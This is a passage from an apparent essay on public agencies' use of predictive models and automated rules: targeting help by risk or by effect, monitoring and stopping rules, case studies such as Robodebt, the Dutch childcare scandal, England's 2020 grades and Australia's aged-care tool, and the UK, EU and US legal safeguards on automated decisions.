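Public employment services also choose what help to offer and to whom. One American scheme gave people claiming unemployment benefits a score from 1 to 20, based on a prediction of how long they would stay on benefits or whether they would use them up. Those with high scores had to attend training and job-search services. Dan Black and colleagues (2003) built a model that predicted time on benefits better than earlier models in other states. But they found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so more accurate predictions would not have made the choice of participants more effective.

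Liu and colleagues describe a Swiss pilot by Stefanie Behncke and colleagues (2009) that instead ranked programmes by their estimated effect. Caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations, so the pilot can't show whether following them would have put more people into work.

### Lead pipes in Flint

Some decisions need no estimate of effects, because the remedy works for nearly everyone who has the problem. Residents of Flint, Michigan, were exposed to high levels of lead for almost two years after officials failed to treat the city's water properly. The city then had to replace the lead pipes connecting homes to the mains but, as *ActiveRemediation* (2018) explains, had no proper inventory of them. Researchers from the University of Michigan built a model to predict which homes had lead pipes.

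Replacing a lead pipe removes that source of lead whoever lives in the house, so crews do the most good by digging where lead is most likely. Digging up a pipe doesn't change what it is made of, so crews also learn at once whether the forecast was right, and the researchers can use the result to improve the next forecast.

In 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), the city inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the pipes at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of 70%. In 2018, the city stopped using the model and dug more widely. Alexis Madrigal reported in *The Atlantic* in January 2019 that the hit rate had fallen to about 15%. Finding 1,000 lead pipes takes about 1,400 digs at a 70% hit rate and about 6,700 at 15%.

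Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because crews had already dug at many of the most likely homes. The digs that found copper pipes still had some value, because they showed residents that their own lines were safe. Residents whose homes the model passed over had only a forecast to rely on, and officials had already failed them once.

Preventing homelessness could be a similar case if the help were effective enough. In Los Angeles County, researchers have predicted who will become homeless so that the county can offer those people a large cash payment. Liu and colleagues argue that a risk forecast is enough to choose whom to help if such payments work so well that differences in effect between people hardly matter. Those differences matter a great deal in the housing office's group A, where 55% of households lose their homes even with help.

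### The claim of the worst-off

If the office gives every payment to B, 600 households in A lose their homes without any help. Many people would object that those in the greatest danger have the first claim on help, even if it does less for them. Philosophers known as prioritarians hold the related view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons to put such people first.

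The office can work out what this would cost.

| Payments to A | Payments to B | Homes saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 200 | 800 | 170 |
| 500 | 500 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50 |

Moving 100 payments from B to A saves 5 homes in A and loses 20 in B. The office should therefore prefer A only if it values one home saved in A more than four in B. An office that ranks by risk without checking the effects applies this weighting without deciding to, though someone might defend it.

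A household's risk of losing its home is also different from how badly off it would be afterwards. A couple in A might be able to move in with relatives, while a parent in B with a disabled child has nowhere to go. The risk score measures only the chance of losing a home, so an office that wants to put the worst-off first also has to record how each household would fare after losing its home.

Those who favour ranking by effect can reply that a tenant who didn't know which group she was in would have good reason to prefer that the office help B, because her chance of losing her home would then be 30%, compared with 35% if it helped A. This reply is weaker for real tenants in A, who know their group and may have been in difficulty for years through no fault of their own.

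A small effect may also mean that the help is poorly designed. If payments do little for A because they cover only part of the debt, the office could test larger payments or an agreement with the landlord to write off some of the arrears. Haushofer and colleagues similarly suggest that a government in Kenya could give cash to those who gain most from it while working to remove whatever keeps the poorest from benefiting.

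The argument changes when the intervention burdens the people who receive it. Cook County, Illinois, once recommended supervised release, which there means electronic monitoring, for defendants above a certain risk score. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision prevented more missed court dates among white defendants than among Black or Hispanic defendants in the same risk category. If so, a single cut-off would impose the same loss of liberty on Black defendants for a smaller public benefit. The estimates are too rough to set policy, but they undermine the claim that choosing by risk is simply efficient. Liu and colleagues argue that officials who think riskier people deserve closer supervision should defend that view on moral grounds.

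An analyst can produce the table of homes saved but has no special authority to choose a row from it. Individual caseworkers shouldn't choose either, because a tenant's chances would depend on which caseworker handled her file. The elected council that sets the budget should decide in public, after hearing from tenants in every group. The majority in a vote may care little about an unpopular group, so the law should forbid some grounds for choosing, such as race. The council could also reserve some payments for A, so nobody is excluded in advance.

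### Better forecasts or more places

The dispute between A and B is so sharp because there are only 1,000 payments for 3,000 households. The number of homes saved is

number of payments × average effect of a payment

If a better ranking raises the average effect of a payment by 10%, it saves as many additional homes as a bigger budget that funds 10% more payments, as long as the additional payments work as well as the existing ones.

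The first improvement in ranking can save a lot of money. Drawing households at random saves 100 homes, while choosing B saves 200. To save 200 by random draw, the office would need another 1,000 payments, which would cost $2 million at $2,000 each. A lottery to find out which group benefits most would probably cost much less.

Later improvements in targeting are usually smaller. Suppose the office already uses a rough rule to send 800 payments to B and 200 to the other groups, which saves 170 homes. With a more accurate model, it would send 900 of the 1,000 payments to B and save 185 homes. The office could also save 15 more homes by keeping the rough rule and making about 88 more payments, for roughly $176,000. If the model would cost more than that to buy, run and check, the office should spend the money on more rent payments instead.

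Ranking also matters less when places are less scarce, and with 3,000 payments the office wouldn't need to rank anyone. Athey and colleagues estimate that reminding a well-chosen half of the students would achieve about 75% of the benefit of reminding them all. That is a good result for a ranking, but a text message costs almost nothing, so the university would do better to remind everyone, unless too many messages lead students to ignore them.

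Advising is much harder to expand than text messaging because each new group of 150 students needs another adviser's salary, so a university has more reason to choose carefully who gets an adviser. But forecasting who is at risk doesn't give advisers more time. Wisconsin's forecasts already separate pupils well by risk, while the evidence that schools can help the pupils identified is still weak. The state would probably gain more by paying for tutoring or counselling in its five worst-affected schools, and testing whether it works, than by trying to raise the forecasts' AUC above 0.80.

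## Running the system: monitoring, appeals and legal duties

Wisconsin had used its dropout forecasts for about ten years before researchers published a test of whether the warnings helped pupils. An agency can find out much sooner whether a system helps if it plans its checks before launch. Readable systems need these checks as much as opaque ones, because some of the worst failures in public administration came from formulas that anyone could have calculated by hand.

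### Silent trials and live tests

A silent trial like Allegheny County's would show the benefits office whether the inputs arrive in time, how many claims the model would flag in a normal week and how well the scores match later outcomes. It can't show how officials will respond to the scores or how inspections will affect claimants. To learn that, the office needs a live test in which the model influences decisions about a small number of people for a short period. If the office chooses those people at random, it can compare them with everyone else.

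Amsterdam took this approach with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun described the project in *MIT Technology Review* in June 2025. The city chose a readable additive model, like the one for pneumonia. Smart Check used 15 facts and left out nationality, gender and age. The city paid for an outside review and consulted a council that represents benefit recipients, which opposed the project. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The analysts reweighted the training cases, and the gap shrank in tests.

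In 2023 the city tried the model on almost 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with more wrong flags for Dutch applicants and for women. Part of this reversal may have been chance, since the numbers were small. The model also chose cases no better than caseworkers did, and the city abandoned it. The city had wanted a model fairer and more accurate than its staff, and the pilot gave no evidence that it was either. Without the live test, the city would have relied on the encouraging results from old cases and applied the model to every new applicant.

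### Random samples and stopping rules

Once a model is in use, the benefits office mostly inspects the claims it flags, so the records contain plenty of evidence about false positives but almost none about the wrong claims the model misses. To fill this gap, officials can decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's scores. In the original test, 100 of the 8,650 unflagged claims were wrong, or about 12 in 1,000. If a random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims contains 30 wrong ones a year later, claimants are probably making a mistake that was rare in the training cases. Sampling also keeps officials in practice and provides cases for retraining that the model's scores have not influenced.

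A stopping rule sets in advance the result at which the agency will suspend the system. About 30% of the model's flags were right in the original test, so if the office inspects 300 flagged claims a month, it should find about 90 wrong claims. If it suspended the model after any month with fewer than 75, it would have more than a one-in-four chance of suspending it within a year, even if the model worked as well as ever. With a limit of 66, that chance is below 2%, and the office would still have a nearly 80% chance of catching, in the first month, a fall in the share of correct flags from 30% to 20%.

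The office has to choose the limit before launch, because a team that has worked on a model for two years can usually find a reason to dismiss poor results from a single month. It should also set limits for each group of claimants and for the number of successful appeals. Someone outside the project needs the power to suspend the model, and officials need another way to choose claims, such as the two-fact rule, while it is suspended.

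### When the law changes and the software doesn't

Forecasts can become less accurate as conditions change, a problem analysts call drift. Changes to Google's search page may have caused this in Google Flu Trends. An office can check for drift by comparing each month's inputs and outcomes with those from the training period, but this won't reveal a change in the law.

Australian agencies used automated processes to cancel the payments of jobseekers who had not met their obligations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that cancellations under one section of the law were unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework*. Parliament had let officials choose whether to cancel, but the software continued to treat cancellation as mandatory. The Ombudsman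 counted 964 people who lost payments unlawfully between April 2022 and July 2024. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) also cites an estimate from Economic Justice Australia, a legal advocacy group, of about 310,000 unlawful cancellations between 2020 and 2024.

An accuracy check would have found nothing wrong, because the software did what its designers intended. To catch this kind of failure, a lawyer has to compare the rules in the code with the statute whenever either changes.

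### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government began in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. A computer compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further evidence, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

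For example, a woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, claim benefits only while she is out of work, and truthfully report no income for those fortnights. Averaging her annual income would give $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above $150, the system would calculate an overpayment of $425 for each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, and demand $5,525 that she does not owe.

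Officials had long used mismatches with tax records as a reason to investigate, and could then ask the employer for details. Robodebt treated the mismatch itself as a debt and left people to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years before. The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people. A Senate committee accepted the description of the scheme as a "massive failure of public administration" (quoted in *Robodebt*, on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2022). People complained to the Ombudsman about poor communication, missing records and delays in reassessing debts, according to an official report quoted by barnoldlaw (2021).

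A silent trial on a few hundred people whose payslips the department already held would have exposed the error. Legal checks existed, but the government did not act on them. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law, according to the Royal Commission's 2023 report on the scheme. In 2017, members of an appeals tribunal began to set aside debts calculated by averaging. The department accepted those rulings in the individual cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. It stopped only in November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court. A stopping rule based on lost appeals would have required the department to suspend the scheme much earlier.

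The main causes were a false assumption about income and the government's use of it without legal authority. Opacity was a minor cause. The letters explained the calculation badly, but the arithmetic was simple, and critics publicly described the flaw soon after the scheme expanded in 2016.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used an opaque model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). An official then examined the applications with the highest scores, but received no explanation for those scores. The Dutch data-protection authority later found that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

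A wrong flag was disastrous because of how the authority applied the benefit law. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare, and the authority could cancel the whole benefit over any shortfall or missing document. Suppose a mother received €18,000 towards a bill of €20,000 but could prove that she had paid only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. She might have to repay the full €18,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families and left many with debts they couldn't pay. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

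Officials also pursued many families without using the model. In one early case, they stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they suspected the agency that arranged the childcare. Secrecy made such decisions hard to fight, and some parents who asked for their files received pages almost entirely blacked out.

With a readable model, an auditor could have noticed the nationality input at once. The authority could also have inspected a random sample of applications and compared how often the model wrongly flagged each nationality, a check that also works on opaque models. Neither check would have changed the penalty for a small mistake. To change that, parents needed a court willing to consider whether the penalty was proportionate.

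### England's 2020 exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to propose a grade for every pupil and to rank the pupils in each subject. It then used a formula to keep grades in line with earlier years. The formula took the grades the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous few years and adjusted them if the current pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams. Ofqual then assigned the resulting grades to pupils in rank order.

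If a school had 20 chemistry pupils and the formula predicted that one in twenty would fail, the pupil ranked last failed, whatever grade her teacher had proposed. Pupils in very small classes, which had too few past results to use, received their teachers' grades, which were usually more generous. Private schools had more of these classes, and their share of A and A* grades at A-level, the exams taken at 18, rose by almost five percentage points, compared with about two points at comprehensive schools.

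About 39% of A-level results were lower than the teacher's grade. After four days of protest, the government withdrew the results and let pupils keep their teachers' grades. Ofqual had tested several formulas on the previous year's results, and in many large subjects the one it chose gave at least a third of pupils the wrong grade. Teachers had not ranked pupils in earlier years, so Ofqual had to use rankings based on actual exam marks, which made the formula look more accurate than it was.

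Ofqual published the method only on results day, in a report of more than 300 pages. Critics quickly found its weaknesses, but too late for anyone to correct the grades before pupils lost university places. Pupils also had no right to appeal on the ground that they would have done better in the exam. The formula kept the national distribution of grades fairly stable, which was one of its aims. But a pupil expects a grade to reflect her own work, and the formula used almost no information about that work except her place in a list.

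### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Since 1 November 2025, a rules-based algorithm (Healthed, *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*) has set the funding that older Australians receive for care at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm converts the answers into one of eight funding levels, and another sets the person's priority. The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level can change the funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 (Hindustan Times, *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*).

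The government had a serious reason for limiting discretion. Senior official Greg Pugh told a Senate inquiry that, under the old system, people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Officials approved about 20% to 25% of care packages at the highest level nationally, but as many as 60% in some places, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. An algorithm removes that variation, but it can also be consistently wrong. No public evidence shows that this one's funding levels match the care people turn out to need. Its designers relied on experts' estimates of how much support each set of answers implied.

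Assessors can't correct the result. Julia Atkinson, another official, told the inquiry that an assessor's only decisions are to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. Assessors can add notes, for example about a need that none of the available answers covers. These notes help them write a support plan but do not affect the funding level.

Older people had requested 834 internal reviews by July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. At an earlier count, the department had completed 181 reviews and changed 24 decisions, or 13%. The tool's error rate could be lower than this, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result, or higher, because reviewers may miss errors if they have to use the same algorithm. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight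 of aged care assessment tool* reports that the industry body Ageing Australia had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, which shows that errors occur but not how often.

The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 includes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months, according to Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). The Ombudsman found the department's administration of the system unreasonable and called the tool a "technological black box", although it uses rules rather than a learned model. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 later assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for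 Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

He didn't test whether the funding levels were clinically correct. The department could test this by asking independent clinicians to assess 400 randomly chosen people without seeing the algorithm's results. If the clinicians disagreed with the algorithm in 10% of cases, the margin of error on that figure would be about three percentage points. A second clinician would have to assess some of the same people, because clinicians also disagree with one another.

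Politicians have disputed where the ban on overrides comes from. In *Senate Speech* (2026), Senator Paul Scarr said that he had found it in a user guide and that the relevant rule didn't mention overrides. Internal advice from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, released in *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), relies on a provision that assessors must set funding levels by the method in the rules. If that method is the algorithm, assessors cannot override its result, even if the rules never mention overrides. The Ombudsman agreed that assessors lack the power to override, but criticised the department for failing to understand the legal framework it had created.

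On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. Only the governing Labor party voted against it. Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, claimed that the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) describes that figure as unsubstantiated. Rae proposed that assessors instead refer a small number of difficult cases to the head of the department.

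In August the Senate also backed a motion to abolish the tool, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026), but the motion could not change the law. The department published its scoring rules on 6 October. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that in November a Senate committee was still asking for a legal power to override the algorithms.

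If Australia restores overrides, the old differences between regions could return. To guard against this, the department could require a written reason for each override, compare overrides by region, and have a second clinician check a random sample. The bill's power to raise funding but not lower it would also push up costs, so parliament would have to find more money or accept longer waits.

### Notice and reasons

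People can challenge an automated decision only if they know about it. In October 2025 Australia's Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. The percentages in Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* imply that four agencies disclosed their use of automation in the information they must publish, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must state what kinds of significant decisions a computer program makes or helps to make, as Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* explains. These policies will tell the public that a system exists, but a claimant also needs to know how it affected her case.

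Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, staff review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will make every payment decision. The department withholds some of the model's criteria to protect the benefit system, presumably because dishonest claimants could use them to avoid a review.

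That justifies keeping some criteria secret, but not everything about the model. A claimant can't change her age to avoid a review, and nobody could use a table of error rates by age, disability and nationality to cheat. These figures matter because, according to researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab, the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad.

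The researchers also say that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. Whether this is a poor result depends on how often reviews of randomly chosen claims would find one. The department already examines a random sample of claims each year to estimate fraud and error, so it could publish a comparison of those results with the model's. Its most senior official, Sarah Healey, said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. To turn this into a stopping rule, the department would have to state the result it expects and what it will do if the model falls short.

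### Appeals against the rule itself

An appeal can fail even if someone reads it carefully, because that person may have to apply the same bad rule. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, worth R370 a month (about US$23), is for people with almost no income. They must apply online, and the system automatically checks government databases and bank accounts. It could treat any deposit as income, including a loan or money received for someone else, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

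The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. Some of the fall came from changes to the eligibility rules rather than mistaken refusals. Refused applicants could appeal only online, which was difficult for people without reliable internet access.

In January 2025 the High Court ruled that several of the regulations were unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in August 2026. The lawsuit could challenge the definition of income, which an ordinary appeal about one bank statement could not. A well-run agency could find the problem without a lawsuit by recording the reason for each successful appeal. Many successful appeals about loans would show that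 the rule was wrong, and the agency could then reopen the cases of people who never appealed.

### Britain's safeguards and the duty to inquire

Article 22C of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's data-protection law, gives rights to people affected by significant decisions that are based on personal data and made without meaningful human involvement. They can receive information about the decision, respond to it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. The article has been in force since 5 February 2026. The law has no checklist for judging whether human involvement is meaningful, but Article 22A requires the agency to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

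Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these rights do not apply if an official is meaningfully involved, even if she relies heavily on a model. An agency therefore has an incentive to add an official to the process. If the Universal Credit staff really decide each payment, Article 22C does not cover those decisions. It is less clear whether choosing someone for an intrusive review is itself a significant decision.

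Huq argues that an older duty can fill the gap. A public authority has to ask itself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to answer it. The House of Lords applied this duty in the *Tameside* case of 1976. The education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish selective grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he hadn't found out whether it could manage without them. The Lords held that the order was unlawful.

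Huq argues that an authority that relies heavily on a model must also inquire into whether the model is suitable and reliable. For the benefits office, this would include checking how often the model's flags are wrong and whether anyone has tested it on claims like the office's own. Courts normally let the authority decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiry it made. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that courts can keep the test, because an authority that relies heavily on a model needs information about its reliability to decide rationally.

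A 2020 Court of Appeal ruling on a different duty supports this approach. The court held that South Wales Police had breached equality law by using facial recognition without trying to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It also held that the manufacturer's commercial secrecy did not excuse the police.

### The European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for explicit consent, contracts that require such decisions, and laws that authorise them and protect the people affected. Under European regulators' guidelines, human involvement counts only if the reviewer considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

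In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a private contract, but the same reasoning could apply to a welfare office that nearly always follows a score.

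In February 2025 the court ruled in another credit case that people have a right to an explanation they can understand of how the system used their data. A company can't satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula. If it claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that decide who is eligible for public benefits. Developers must design such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. An agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

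The duties for these uses were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review.

The Act would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Amsterdam's learned model would meet that definition. Article 22 of the GDPR is broader in this respect, since it covers automated processing of any kind.

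### The United States

The main instruction to American federal agencies is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, whether or not an official is also involved. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The memorandum gives individuals no right to sue and does not bind the states.

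People can sue under the Constitution, which forbids the government from taking away benefits without due process. In 2016 a federal judge in Idaho ruled against the formula the state used to set care budgets for disabled adults, because it was unreliable and the state had not given people adequate notice or a fair way to challenge it.

Software can also limit an official's choices without any learned model. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) cites a study estimating that releases fell by half after Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the options its risk tool could recommend. Agencies normally have to publish a draft of a binding new rule and invite comments. Talbert argues that software changes should go through the same process, but only when the system is mandatory, restricts officials' lawful reasoning and shapes the record a court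 later reads. Without that process, a judge who reads the file can't tell that the software had removed an option.

| Law | When it applies | What the human must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Take a meaningful part in the decision, judged case by case |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision, or a score that strongly determines it, is fully automated | Consider all the relevant data and change the decision |
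| EU AI Act | An agency uses high-risk AI, from December 2027 for public benefits | Understand the system's limits, reverse its output and stop it |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI is a principal basis for a significant federal decision | Oversee the system and intervene, with the detail left to each agency |

Australia's aged-care assessors would not meet the European standard for human involvement, however long they spend with each person, because they can't change the funding level. Australia has no comparable general rule, although the government has asked its Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions. In September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). A government bill on disability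 insurance, however, would let computers make decisions that call for discretion or an evaluative judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, warned that this bill would also make those decisions harder to review.
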